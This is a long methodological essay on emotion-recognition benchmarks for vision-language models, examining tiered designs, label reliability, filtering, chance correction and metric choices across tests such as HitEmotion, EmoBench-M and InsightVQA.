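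One question can also reveal the answer to another. For example, "Which two visual cues most directly show sadness?" gives the model the answer to the perception question about the same image. Asking each question in a new conversation prevents this. Li and colleagues describe an alternative in which the model sees its earlier questions and answers. This is closer to ordinary use, but one mistake or hint can affect every later answer.

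There are compromises between the two designs. In FACET, the perception items and the emotion-prediction items describe different situations, but they share the list of 62 emotions and the scoring rule, so the answer format stays the same. HitEmotion's middle level includes naming emotions in scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, and its top level includes finding the causes of emotions in scenes from the same series. Users could compare these two tasks, which share characters and a style of humour but have different answer formats.

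### Whether the tiers form a ladder

Words such as "level" and "hierarchy" suggest that a model must answer the lower question before it can answer the higher one. Li and colleagues build this assumption into their gated evaluation, which requires a model to score above 75% on a post's perception questions. Each post has four, marked right or wrong, so the model must get all four right. If it mistook the colour of a jumper, the question of why the wearer is crying would be dropped. They say their published results mainly follow this procedure. If so, the cognition scores are based on fewer posts than the perception scores, and their margins of error are wider than the full number of posts suggests.

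Identifying colours is not a step towards working out why someone is crying. Seeing the tears might be, but it isn't necessary for the acceptance-letter post, because the caption alone suggests the cause.

A designer can find questions that don't need the picture by removing inputs. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a test of vision-language models in Polish, removes the image, leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged and scores the answers as before. A second check removes the question but keeps the image and the answer options. If a model still does well without the question, the correct options probably stand out from the wrong ones. For posts with captions, it makes sense to run every question with the caption alone, the picture alone and both together.

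Test designers who commission posts, rather than collecting real ones, are likely to get more questions that the caption alone can answer. In *Donate or Create?*, Bagdon, Combs and colleagues (2025) collected 2,507 posts from 522 people. Some participants wrote posts for the study and chose pictures from a photo library, while others shared real posts from their own accounts. All participants rated how far the text and the image each conveyed the emotion, and how far a reader needed one to understand the other. The pictures in the commissioned posts conveyed less of the emotion and were less necessary for understanding the text. More than half of the real posts had images that contained text, so removing the caption from a real post doesn't always remove all the words.

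Perception questions have the same weakness when the material includes speech. *Words Speak Louder?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) selected 620 video clips in which the speaker's words suggest the wrong sentiment, as when a child beams while saying that Grandpa is here to tell Dad off. Models were asked only whether the speaker's sentiment was positive or negative. Three vision-language models could use the faces in the silent video, but adding a transcript lowered their accuracy by 46 to 53 percentage points because they followed the words instead.

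The researchers chose these clips because the words mislead, so the size of the drop does not show how often models make this mistake on ordinary material. In most ordinary clips the words and the face agree, so a model that relies on the words still answers correctly and its reliance goes unnoticed. Several of the source datasets, including CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI, also supply the lowest levels of HitEmotion and EmoBench-M. A high score at those levels may reflect reading the words more than perceiving faces and voices. RAVDESS avoids this risk because its actors speak the same sentences in different emotions.

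A test of whether a model combines its inputs needs both clips in which the words mislead and clips in which they are right. On the 620 clips with misleading words, reversing the answers of a model that saw only the transcripts would give 94%, without using sound or video. The researchers therefore added 280 clips in which the words are right and a facial expression or gesture misleads, and on these the reversed answers score under 1%.

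When all the tiers use the same items, the answers provide another check on whether the tiers form a ladder. Suppose a model gets the perception question right on 80 of 100 items and the cognition question right on 60. If cognition strictly depended on perception, all 60 would be among the 80. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about 12 items (60% of the remaining 20) to be right on cognition but wrong on perception. Lucky guesses put some items in this group even if the ladder is real, so the evaluator has to allow for the number of answer options. A count near zero would fit a ladder but not prove one, because an unclear picture can make both questions harder. This check is impossible with separate datasets, since no item has both questions.

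### Sorting five questions

Three tests help decide which tier a question belongs in: whether the answer is visible, whether answering requires the accompanying text, and whether it requires knowledge of people. The table applies these tests to five questions from EmoBench-Reddit and InsightVQA. The third question is about the acceptance-letter post, and the fourth is about a photograph of a candle in a box for an energy-saving light bulb, with the text "My new energy-saving bulb arrived".

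| Question | Visible? | Needs the text? | Needs knowledge of people? | Tier in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a cat in the image?" | Yes | No | No | Perception |
| "Based on the scene, what is the most likely weather?" (people sunbathing on a beach) | Mostly | No | Hardly | Cognition |
| "What emotion is the author most likely trying to convey with this post?" | No | Yes | Yes | Cognition |
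| "What effect is created by combining this text and image?" | No | Yes | Yes | Cognition |
| "Which two visual cues most directly show sadness?" | Yes | No | Yes | Understanding (middle) |

The cat question and the two questions that need the text are easy to assign to a tier. EmoBench-Reddit puts the weather question in the cognition tier because it calls for an inference, but if the picture shows a blue sky, a model can answer it by looking. Questions like this may be one reason why GPT-5 did no worse on simple inference than on colour.

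The sadness question is hard to assign to a tier. Its answer, tears and a furrowed brow, is visible in the photograph, which suggests perception. But the person is also looking down and holding a tissue, and choosing between the four cues takes some knowledge of how sadness shows. The wrong options matter as much as the question. If they were "a wooden table and a blue curtain", a model would only have to find the tears, but with "the tissue and the downward gaze" it would have to judge which signs are the most direct, and people might reasonably disagree about that.

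The third test also applies to many questions. Naming the emotion on a face takes knowledge of people, so a strict designer would put almost every emotion question in the cognition tier, as Li and colleagues do. A less strict designer could allow knowledge of common expressions in the perception tier and reserve the cognition tier for questions that need knowledge of situations, such as what an acceptance letter means to the person who receives it. Either rule works if the designer states it and applies it to every question.

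### Whether to use tiers at all

The main argument for tiers is that they help developers diagnose why a model fails. Better image processing might help a model that doesn't notice someone is crying, but it won't do much for one that notices the tears and mistakes relief for grief. Li and colleagues, among other designers, give this reason for using tiers.

Tiers help locate a model's fault only if the lower questions cover what the higher ones depend on. A developer can't infer from a correct answer about a jumper whether the model saw the tears. For the acceptance-letter photograph, it would be more useful to ask first whether the person is crying, then which emotion the post conveys, and finally what makes the person feel that way. A wrong answer to each question would then suggest a different fault, provided the designer had checked which questions could be answered from the caption alone.

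The main argument against tiers is that designers impose the order. HitEmotion and EmoBench-M share many datasets but place some of them at different levels. Three collections of labelled video clips (CH-SIMS, CH-SIMSv2 and MER2023) are on the lowest level of HitEmotion but the middle level of EmoBench-M. The humour dataset UR-FUNNY is on the middle level of HitEmotion but the highest level of EmoBench-M. Luo and colleagues draw on theory of mind for HitEmotion, and Hu and colleagues draw on emotional intelligence for EmoBench-M, but neither theory determines where a particular set of clips belongs. A model could appear to improve at one level and decline at another merely because someone moved a dataset.

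A defender of tiers can reply that many useful classifications are partly conventional, and that a single overall score hides even more. This is fair as long as readers can redraw the boundary between tiers. Readers can do this if the designers publish results for each question type, along with the inputs and answer options, but not if they publish only tier averages. For example, someone who thinks that naming an emotion is perception could move those questions to the perception tier and recalculate the gap.

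## Choosing material and fixing the correct answers

Redrawing the boundary between tiers doesn't help if the reference answers are wrong, and some kinds of answer are much easier to get right than others. A second look at a photograph can settle what colour a jumper is, but it may not settle what the wearer feels, because two careful people can disagree about the same face. The cause of an emotion is even harder to establish, since there can be several and the picture may show none of them.

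Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of disagreement in *MVEI & EmObserver* by asking five graduate students whether statements about the emotions that images evoke were correct. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (similar to Cohen's kappa, but for more than two annotators), was 0.68 on whether an image evokes positive or negative feelings, but only 0.51 on why it evokes a particular emotion. It rose to 0.81 when the statement supplied a background story for the image. Questions about context can therefore have fairly certain answers if the test states the context.

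### How wrong labels change the gap

Let a be the share of questions with a correct reference answer, t the share that the model really gets right, and k the number of options. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels and fall evenly over the wrong options, then:

expected score = a × t + (1 − a) × (1 − t) / (k − 1)

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in both tiers, and each question has four options. If 99% of the colour labels are correct, the model scores about 89% on colour. If 80% of the emotion labels are correct, it scores about 73% on emotion. The 16-point gap comes entirely from the difference in label accuracy.

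Wrong labels can also hide a gap. Suppose a model answers 90% of perception questions but only 70% of cognition questions correctly, and another model wrote the reference answers for the cognition tier. If both models make the same mistake on 20% of the cognition questions, those mistakes are marked correct, and the tested model's cognition score rises to 70 + 20 = 90%, the same as its perception score.

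### Where labels come from

| Source of the label | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The poster's own tag | How the poster describes the post | Other people may be unable to work it out from the post |
| Instructions to an actor | The emotion the actor tried to show | Acted emotion may be plainer than everyday emotion |
| A search keyword | The word someone used to find the image | The image may only be related to the word |
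| Annotators' votes | What most of a small group saw or felt | A single label hides the minority's view |
| A model's output | What another model makes of the same material | The tested models may share its mistakes |

EmoBench-Reddit uses the poster's tag, which has the most authority of these. But a user who tags a picture of an empty kitchen as sad may be thinking of the person who used to cook there. In that case the tag is correct, but missing it doesn't show that a model reasoned badly.

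Search keywords are the weakest source of correct answers. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition* (Bhattacharyya and Wang, 2025) points out that the makers of many image datasets searched the web for emotion words, which also brings up images that don't evoke the emotion.

Votes are better but take many hours to collect. According to Wu and colleagues, ArtEmis, a dataset of responses to art, took 6,788 crowd workers 11,138 hours. Reducing votes to one label also loses information. If 55 of 100 viewers feel awe at a picture of a storm and 45 feel fear, a model that answers "fear" scores no better than one that answers "amusement". *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026) addresses this by scoring models both on the dominant emotion and on how closely their answers match the whole distribution of emotions.

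### Discarding disputed clips

Designers who reuse older datasets inherit their labels, mistakes included. For EmoBench-M, Hu and colleagues tried to remove the mistakes with a filter:

1. Three graduate students with research experience in emotion and computing each choose a label for the clip from the dataset's list.
2. The label with the most votes becomes the reviewers' answer.
3. The clip stays in the test only if this answer matches the original label.
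4. If more than 500 clips remain for a task, the researchers delete clips at random from whichever label is most common at that point, until 500 are left.

If a clip's original label is "fearful", the clip stays when two of the three reviewers choose "fearful". If two choose "sad" instead, it is removed, even if "sad" is the better label, because the reviewers' answer never replaces the original. The rule doesn't cover cases where all three reviewers choose different labels. It also can't have worked in this form for the 80 clips about why an audience laughed, because those have written explanations instead of labels.

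The filter also makes the test easier. If each reviewer independently picks the original label with probability p, the chance that at least two of the three do so is:

chance of keeping the clip = p² × (3 − 2p)

A clear clip with p = 0.95 has a 99% chance of passing the filter, while an ambiguous clip with p = 0.5 has a 50% chance. If a dataset has equal numbers of each, clear clips make up two thirds of what is left after filtering. If a model gets 90% of the clear clips and 50% of the ambiguous ones right, filtering would raise its score from 70% to about 77% without any improvement in the model.

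The filter is stricter when a task has more labels. Three reviewers guessing at random would keep half the clips in a two-label task such as sarcasm, but only about 4% in the eight-label speech task. Wrong labels are therefore more likely to pass the filter at EmoBench-M's highest level, where humour and sarcasm have two labels each, than in the speech and song tasks at the lowest level.

Hu and colleagues say they prioritized reliable labels over ambiguity. This is sensible for ranking models, because wrong labels add noise to every score. It is less suitable for estimating how a model would do on ordinary clips, many of which are ambiguous.

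In *E³mo-Bench*, a test built on 2,524 videos, Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026) deliberately keep difficult material. About 30% of the clips in their larger set have conflicting cues or mixed emotions, such as joy with sorrow, and people checked that each mixture was plausible. About half the clips are easy, and the rest are of intermediate difficulty. Designers who mark difficulty can report separate scores for clear and ambiguous clips.

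### Labels from classifiers that agree

Wang and colleagues collected 351,165 images for InsightVQA from six sources, including the stock-photo sites Pexels and Pixabay, using more than 1,500 emotion-related keywords. That was far too many to label by hand, so they adapted CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers, to an existing emotion dataset called EmoSet. An algorithm grouped the resulting lists into nine clusters, and the researchers matched eight to emotions and the ninth to "neutral".

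Two specialised emotion classifiers, SMKD-VEA and EmotionCLIP, also labelled the images. An image stayed in the set if at least one classifier's label matched the emotion of the image's cluster.

| Stage | Images left |
|---|---|
| Collection, after removal of duplicates | 351,165 |
| Neutral and borderline images removed, and at least one classifier agrees | 214,015 |
| No more than 20,000 images per emotion | 139,752 |
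| Images that people rejected removed | 138,008 |

The labels are more secure for some emotions than for others. Both classifiers agreed with the cluster on nearly all the images of awe, but only one agreed with it on most images of disgust. When an emotion had more than 20,000 images, the researchers preferred those on which all three systems agreed, and then those with the highest confidence. Like the filter in EmoBench-M, this favours easy images.

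Eight experts reviewed a sample of 6,400 images, with three experts assigned to each image. At least two of the three accepted the label for 92.5% of the images. The experts saw the proposed label and could accept or correct it, which is a weaker test than asking them to name the emotion themselves. Someone shown a sunset labelled "awe" may well accept the label even if they would have chosen "contentment".

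The experts could remove only the images they saw. If the 7.5% failure rate also applies to the other 130,000 or so, about 10,000 images still have labels that the experts would have rejected.

Models also wrote the questions and answers for the upper tiers. Qwen3-VL-32B received each image with its emotion label and listed visible signs of the emotion. A separate program checked whether these signs were in the image, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 turned them into questions and answers. Qwen3-VL then checked the results against the image, so it could easily repeat any mistakes it had made in reading the image the first time. For the cognition tier, a small Gemini model suggested responses, guided by 24 expert-written examples.

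Three experts checked 7,200 of the finished annotations and judged 92.6% of the answers correct. Each expert checked a separate batch, so this figure doesn't show how often they would have disagreed.

### Testing the models that were unfit to label

Wang and colleagues first planned to label the images by a vote of five models, including the general vision-language models QwenVL and InternVL. They dropped these two because each labelled more than half of the images "contentment", while the specialised classifiers spread their answers fairly evenly. They later tested newer models from both families, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, against the classifiers' labels.

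Leaving the two models out was reasonable, since a labeller that gives the same answer half the time is little use for a balanced test. Testing their successors is also reasonable if general models overuse "contentment". But Wang and colleagues don't describe asking people to label a random sample of the original 351,165 images. The experts saw only images that had already passed the classifiers, so their 92.5% pass rate doesn't show how many of the original images people would have called content. The share could be high, because calm and pleasant scenes are common on stock-photo sites.

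Only 14% of the images in the final selection have the label "contentment", so a model that gave this answer for half of them would be wrong on at least 36%. The finished questions limit these errors by offering just four options, because a model cannot choose "contentment" when it is not among them.

Whether models lean towards positive or negative answers may also depend on whether the prompt includes a list of emotions. Bhattacharyya and Wang found that models given a list tended to mistake negative images for positive ones more often than the reverse. Without a list, the tendency reversed in every model they tested except GPT-4o.

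People could label a few hundred images from the unfiltered pool without seeing any suggested answers. Their labels would show whether the general models or the classifiers were further from human judgement.

### Expressed and evoked emotion

A carefully chosen label can still be wrong if it describes the wrong person's emotion. InsightVQA's mixed question wordings carry this risk, but each clip in E³mo-Bench targets only one kind of emotion, either expressed or evoked. Clips in the expressed set test what people show through their faces and bodies, while those in the evoked set test the response to the whole scene and its sound. Gao and colleagues used a face detector to help sort the clips and dropped those for which it gave an unclear result.

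The table shows results for four models, in per cent. The first two columns cover yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score about 40%. In the naming task, models list emotions in their own words, and the score measures how closely their list matches the reference.

| Model | Questions, expressed | Questions, evoked | Naming, expressed | Naming, evoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
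| GPT-5.4 | 61.7 | 58.3 | 53.3 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 61.4 | 60.1 | 49.9 | 54.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.2 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.8 | 54.7 | 47.9 | 54.5 |

All four models do slightly better on expressed emotion when they answer questions, but better on evoked emotion when they name the emotion. Any claim that models are better at one kind of emotion therefore needs to specify the task. Gao and colleagues suggest that subtle facial cues make expressed emotion harder to name. But the two sets use clips from different sources, so the difference could also come from the material.

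Sorting clips by facial expression means that a clip of a grinning burglar can test only whether a model recognizes the burglar's amusement, not the viewer's fear. The test therefore can't show whether a model can distinguish the two emotions when one clip contains both.

GPT-5.4 has the highest naming scores in both sets, but it also helped draft the reference lists. People checked all the lists, which reduces this advantage but may not remove it, because a checker is more likely to accept a plausible word than to think of a better one.

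For ratings such as how pleasant a clip feels, Gao and colleagues mostly asked people to compare two clips instead of giving each a number. Each clip i has an unknown score μᵢ, and the method estimates the scores that best explain the comparisons:

chance of ranking clip i above clip j = 1 / (1 + exp(−(μᵢ − μⱼ − δ)))

The constant δ allows for ties. If clip i scores one point higher than clip j and δ is 0.3, a reliable annotator ranks i higher 67% of the time, ranks j higher 21% and calls a tie 12%. The method also estimates each annotator's reliability and gives less weight to people who seem to guess. It cost about 60% as much as conventional ratings.

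### Judging statements instead of choosing labels

In MVEI, the test by Wu and colleagues, the model sees an image and a statement and decides whether the statement is correct. An image therefore doesn't need a single correct emotion. For a picture of a storm, "the image might evoke awe" and "the image might evoke fear" can both be correct.

The researchers took 17,716 images from EmoSet and had nine models suggest emotions for them. They kept the emotions with the most support among the models, and had the models write an explanation, a background story and an imagined viewer for each. To make false statements, they mixed these parts up, for example by pairing joy with a story that suggests grief.

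The five graduate students then checked 3,164 statements, and at least four of them agreed with the automatic label in 90.6% of cases. The researchers corrected labels that the students had rejected and dropped ambiguous statements, which left 3,086. All five students accepted the automatic label in 54% of cases and exactly four did in 37%, but exactly three did in only 1.4%. If the students had judged independently and been equally likely to agree with the label, the last figure would be about 9%. One student may have dissented often, or some may have discussed their answers.

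The table gives the percentage of correct judgements for two of the stronger general models and for people. Random guessing would score 50%. The human figures are averages for 25 participants on 300 statements.

| | Positive or negative | Explanation | Background story | Imagined viewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.7 | 75.5 | 81.7 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 87.2 | 82.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 | 82.2 |
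| People | 92.3 | 90.1 | 95.3 | 89.6 | 91.6 |

ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro has the highest total score of any general model in the study, about 9 points below people. GPT-5.5 scores 6 points lower on explanations than on judging whether feelings are positive or negative, but people also score 2 points lower. Part of the model's drop may therefore come from less certainty about which explanations are correct.

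The format works only if models need the image to answer. When Wu and colleagues replaced every image with a black one, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell to 49%, about the level of guessing. Some models still got nearly 70% of the background-story statements right, so the text of those statements contains clues to the answers. The nine models that wrote the statements did not rank systematically higher than others on the test, so using them as writers seems to have caused little bias.

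A model can be marked wrong without misreading the emotion. In one example, the statement says that a man in a colourful costume is holding a flower and feels joy. The reference answer is "incorrect" because he is holding a globe, not a flower. InternVL3-78B identified the globe but still labelled the statement correct because the rest of it fitted. Whether that is an error depends on how strictly one reads "correct".

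### When people side with the model

Bhattacharyya and Wang checked whether models' answers were actually wrong when they did not match the dataset's label for the emotion an image evokes. They took about 500 such answers from four models, including GPT-4o. Raters saw each image for three to five seconds with both labels, without knowing which was the model's. They could prefer either label, accept both or reject both.

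| Type of error | Example | What the raters preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Positive instead of negative, or the reverse | Amusement for sadness | Mostly the dataset's label |
| Right side, wrong intensity | Anger for sadness | The dataset's label, but they accepted both much more often |
| Right side and intensity, wrong emotion | Anger for fear | The model's label more often than the dataset's |

In some cases, the dataset's label described the emotion of a person in the picture, while the model had correctly named the viewer's emotion. The raters rarely rejected both labels.

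These results don't give the share of all errors that people would accept, because the researchers sampled about the same number of each type of error, however common it was. In two of the four datasets, they had also selected images that a trained classifier got wrong or was less than 80% confident about, which probably over-represents images with bad labels. Most of the raters were graduate students from the researchers' own team, and the models are now old.

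The method is still worth copying. If a model matches the label on 60 of 100 questions and blind raters prefer its answer to the label on 10 of the other 40, its score should arguably be 70%. Raters should also check a sample of the matching answers, because some of those labels may be wrong too, and checking only the mismatches can raise a score but never lower it.

### Test items in the training data

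A model may have seen a test item during training. Most of the images in Bhattacharyya and Wang's test come from the internet, and they acknowledge that some may have been in the models' training data. Outsiders can't check this for a closed model such as GPT-4o. Having seen an image helps a model little unless the image came with its published label, which can give the model the answer.

Leaked labels can change the gap between perception and cognition scores when the tiers have labels of different ages. If a designer takes emotion labels from an old public dataset and writes new questions about causes, leaked labels raise the perception score but not the cognition score. EmoBench-M uses public datasets from 2016 to 2024 on its three levels, so some of its answers have been available for much longer than others. Gao and colleagues also reused old videos but gave them new labels, which makes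 the published labels less useful to a model.

Later models may also see a test's answers in training once the test is published. The EmoBench-Reddit data has been public since November 2025, so a newer model could do well on it partly because it has seen the answers. A designer can guard against this by keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the public and private questions.

Developers who train a model on part of their own dataset must keep the training data separate from the test. Wu and colleagues removed samples that overlapped with MVEI before training their model, EmObserver, which scored 86.2%. The full collection has about 26 statements per image, so developers should remove every statement about a test image, not just the one in the test.

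### Whose emotions count as correct

Bhattacharyya and Wang's raters all lived in North America. Their preferences are evidence that people there find some labels doubtful, but viewers elsewhere might prefer the dataset's labels.

In EmoBench-M, three of the five datasets on the middle level are Chinese, while the humour and sarcasm clips on the highest level come from English-language talks and television. A model trained mainly on English could do better on the highest level for that reason alone. The filter may add to this effect, because reviewers who don't know the background to a joke will tend to vote against the label, and the clip is then removed from the test.

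Some statements in MVEI describe a viewer, and the model being tested must choose which of two emotions that person is more likely to feel. A designer could use the same format to specify a viewer's country or religion instead of assuming that everyone reacts alike. But the viewers in MVEI were invented by models, and a tested model with the same stereotypes could score well without knowing how such people really feel. To learn how they feel, the designer would have to ask people who fit the description.

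## Comparing scores between tiers

Even with reliable labels, scores from two tiers may not be comparable. If the perception questions have three options and the cognition questions have two, guessing raises the cognition score more. If the evaluator measures accuracy in one tier and similarity of wording in the other, the difference between the scores has no clear meaning. HitEmotion, EmoBench-M and InsightVQA all have problems of this kind. In each, the gap between tiers changes size or even direction depending on how one treats the tasks behind the averages.

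### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Its accuracy is then:

accuracy = s + (1 − s) × chance

Here, chance is the accuracy of blind guessing, such as 0.25 with four options. Solving for s gives the chance-corrected accuracy:

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing scores 0, a perfect result scores 1, and a model that does worse than guessing gets a negative number.

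The multiple-choice tasks in HitEmotion have between two and eight options, so the correction matters a good deal. The table applies it to three tasks, using Luo and colleagues' results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This model has the highest average in every tier among the 17 existing models they tested.

| Task | Tier | Options | Accuracy | Corrected | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment shown by a face | Lowest | 3 | 78.4% | 0.68 | ±0.06 |
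| Sarcasm | Highest | 2 | 66.6% | 0.33 | ±0.08 |
| Sentiment of a meme | Lowest | 5 | 29.0% | 0.11 | ±0.02 |

The raw scores for faces and sarcasm are only 12 points apart, but the corrected score for faces is twice as high. An accuracy of 66.6% is only 16.6 points above the 50% expected from random guessing.

The meme score is the weakest of the three, although memes belong to the lowest tier. Gemini 2.5 Pro is still close to guessing after the correction for the task's five options. None of the 17 models scores above 31.4% on memes. They may all find memes hard, or the labels may be unreliable. Human scores would help to decide which, but the results tables for HitEmotion don't include any.

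On sarcasm, the 17 models average 53.2%, or 0.06 after correction for chance. VideoLLaMA3-7B, a small open model, gets 37.6%, or −0.25 after correction. Guessing would almost never score that low on 500 clips. The model may have a consistent bias towards the wrong answer, or it may have written answers that the scoring script couldn't parse.

The correction assumes that a model either identifies the right answer or guesses at random among all the options, but real models can often rule out some of them. A model that always narrows eight emotions down to the right one and one other, then picks between them at random, scores about 50%. This corrects to 0.43, although the model never identifies the answer with certainty.

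The corrected score also depends on which kind of guessing counts as chance. If 60% of the clips in a three-option task are positive, a program that always answers "positive" scores 60%, which corrects to 0.40 if chance is one in three. When one label is that common, its share of the clips is the better baseline.

### What goes into a tier average

Luo and colleagues write that their results form a "clear performance hierarchy", with scores falling as tasks become more demanding. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average falls from 62.5 over the ten tasks of the lowest tier to 54.1 over the eight of the middle tier, then rises slightly to 55.3 over the six of the highest.

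The main evidence offered for the hierarchy is the number of tasks in each tier with an average score above 60: three in the lowest tier, two in the middle and none in the highest. But when corrected for chance, 60% accuracy becomes 0.54 on a task with eight options and only 0.20 on a task with two. The three tasks in the lowest tier that score above 60 are also the only ones in that tier with three or fewer options.

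The averages also combine several kinds of score. All ten tasks in the lowest tier use accuracy. In the highest tier, two tasks use accuracy, two use grades from a model judge, and two use versions of the F1 score, which suits tasks where the model must produce a list.

For example, suppose a model has to find the emotions in a scene and match each one with its cause. It lists five pairs, three of which are correct, and the reference answer contains six. Its precision is 3/5, because three of its five pairs are correct, and its recall is 3/6, because it found three of the six. F1 combines the two:

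F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 1.1 = 0.55

This task has no answer options, so guessing would score almost nothing. An F1 score of 55 is therefore much further above chance than 55% accuracy on a two-option task, where guessing would average 50%.

The two F1 tasks account for much of the low average in the highest tier. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 33.3 on matching emotions with causes and 41.2 on questions about changes of sentiment during a conversation, which give credit only for exact matches. The table gives the tier averages for the four closed models, calculated from the published task scores.

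| Model | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Highest, without the two F1 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 48.9 | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.1 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.1 | 50.6 | 47.9 | 58.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5 | 54.1 | 55.3 | 64.3 |

The raw averages of the first three models fall from tier to tier, as Luo and colleagues say, but without the two F1 tasks, all four models score higher in the highest tier than in the lowest. The decline therefore comes from tasks that differ from the rest in both subject and scoring, and the averages can't show which difference matters. The F1 tasks are still worth keeping, because matching an emotion with its cause is closer to explaining it than most HitEmotion tasks are.

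How the tasks are weighted also affects the result. They range in size from 64 film clips to 2,000 images, but a plain average of task scores counts each task equally. The next table compares three ways of averaging Gemini 2.5 Pro's results.

| Method | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task counts equally | 62.5 | 54.1 | 55.3 |
| Each question counts equally | 55.1 | 61.2 | 56.7 |
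| Accuracy tasks with a stated number of options, corrected for chance | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

If each question counts equally, the lowest tier scores lowest, mainly because the 2,000 memes make up a quarter of its questions. Counting tasks equally is probably better when they are meant to represent different skills, but the theory behind HitEmotion doesn't require it.

The last row avoids mixing different kinds of score, but it leaves only four tasks in the middle tier and two in the highest. One of those two has just 64 clips, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy of 66.13% has a margin of error of about 12 points. (No whole number of clips out of 64 gives 66.13%, but 41 out of 62 does, so the model may have failed to answer two.) The corrected scores suggest that the lowest tier is somewhat easier than the others, but they support few other conclusions.

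These figures all come from ordinary prompts. Luo and colleagues also tried prompts that guide a model through theory-of-mind reasoning, and these raised the closed models' scores.

### EmoBench-M and its human scores

On EmoBench-M, scores are highest on the highest tier. Hu and colleagues tested 27 models for the January 2026 version of their paper, and Gemini 3.0 Pro had the highest overall score, 70.5. They also reported human scores in the first version, published in 2025. The table shows both, along with the scores for random guessing and the corrected values.

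| | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 69.3 | 62.3 | 80.0 |
| People | 62.0 | 84.4 | 72.7 |
| Random guessing | 23.1 | 19.8 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, corrected | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| People, corrected | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The baseline of 33.3 for the highest tier is the average of 50% for humour, 50% for sarcasm and zero for the written explanations of laughter. After the correction, Gemini 3.0 Pro still scores higher in the highest tier than in the lowest, by 0.10, compared with 10.7 points before the correction.

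These corrections are approximate because they start from tier averages. Correcting each task before averaging is better. For the lowest tier, the result is the same, 0.60. The difference is larger in the highest tier, as seen in the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model.

| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published average | 61.4 | 53.4 | 72.0 |
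| Multiple-choice tasks only, each corrected for chance | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

This model's published average is nearly 11 points higher in the highest tier than in the lowest, but after correction it is slightly lower. Its 79.2% on humour becomes 0.58, and its 64.8% on sarcasm becomes 0.30. Its score of 71.9 for explaining laughter is a grade from a model judge rather than an accuracy, so it should not be included in an average of corrected accuracies.

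That grade strongly affects the published average because the laughter task counts for a third of the tier, despite having only 80 clips. Humour and sarcasm have 948 clips between them. InternVL2.5-78B, an open model, averages 70.6% on humour and sarcasm, ahead of GLM-4V-Plus with 67.3%. But the judge gave it 38.2 for laughter and gave GLM-4V-Plus 74.2, so InternVL2.5-78B's tier average is almost 10 points lower.

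One task lowers the average in the middle tier. It requires a model to name both a speaker's emotion, from seven options, and the speaker's intent, from eight. The tier's random baseline of 19.8 can be reproduced only if a model must get both right to earn credit, which random guessing would do about once in 56 attempts. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 11.1% on this task, which is what a model would score if it got each part right a third of the time, independently of the other. Without this task, Gemini's average in the middle tier would be 63.9, above its 61.4 in the lowest tier.

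People score 10.7 points higher in the highest tier than in the lowest, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 10.6 points higher. Whatever makes the lowest tier hard seems to affect both. It could be the material, such as songs in which "calm" and "neutral" are separate answers, or labeling mistakes that the filter didn't remove.

In the middle tier, people score 84.4, 31 points above Gemini 2.0 Flash and 22 above Gemini 3.0 Pro. In the 2025 version of the paper, Hu and colleagues concluded that models do reasonably well at basic recognition but struggle with conversation and socially complex emotion. The human scores support this conclusion for conversation but not for socially complex emotion, where Gemini 2.0 Flash came within a point of the human score and Gemini 3.0 Pro has since passed it.

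Even so, the human score of 72.7 is a weak standard for the highest tier. Hu and colleagues attribute it to cultural differences between the people they tested and the English-language clips. Viewers who grew up with such programmes might score much higher, and could then outperform the models.

People also presumably watched with the sound on, while many of the models could not process audio. No open model that received video without sound scored above 44.2% on acted speech, where the words don't reveal the emotion. Qwen2-Audio, a small model that receives audio but no video, scored 71.7%, close to Gemini 3.0 Pro's 72.1%. For a model without sound, a low score in the lowest tier mostly reflects the missing audio, which makes the gap between that tier and the higher ones look smaller than it would with audio.

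### When the tiers have different measures

InsightVQA scores perception by accuracy and understanding by BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are. GPT-4o's published scores are 50.6% on perception and 88.3 on understanding, but because the metrics differ, the 38-point difference doesn't show that the model is worse at perception.

BERTScore works as follows:

1. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, in the answer and in the reference into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context.
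2. A program finds the closest match in the reference for each word in the answer. The average similarity of these matches is the precision.
3. The program does the same in the other direction, from the reference to the answer, to get the recall.
4. F1 combines the two, using the same formula as before.

Suppose the reference answer is "Tears on the cheek and a furrowed brow show sadness" and a model answers "Tissue in the hand and a furrowed brow show sadness". Seven of the ten words are the same. If those seven have a similarity of 1 each and the other three 0.6 each, the score is (7 + 1.8) / 10 = 0.88. The model got one of the two signs wrong and would get no credit on a multiple-choice question, but its BERTScore is about as high as GPT-4o's.

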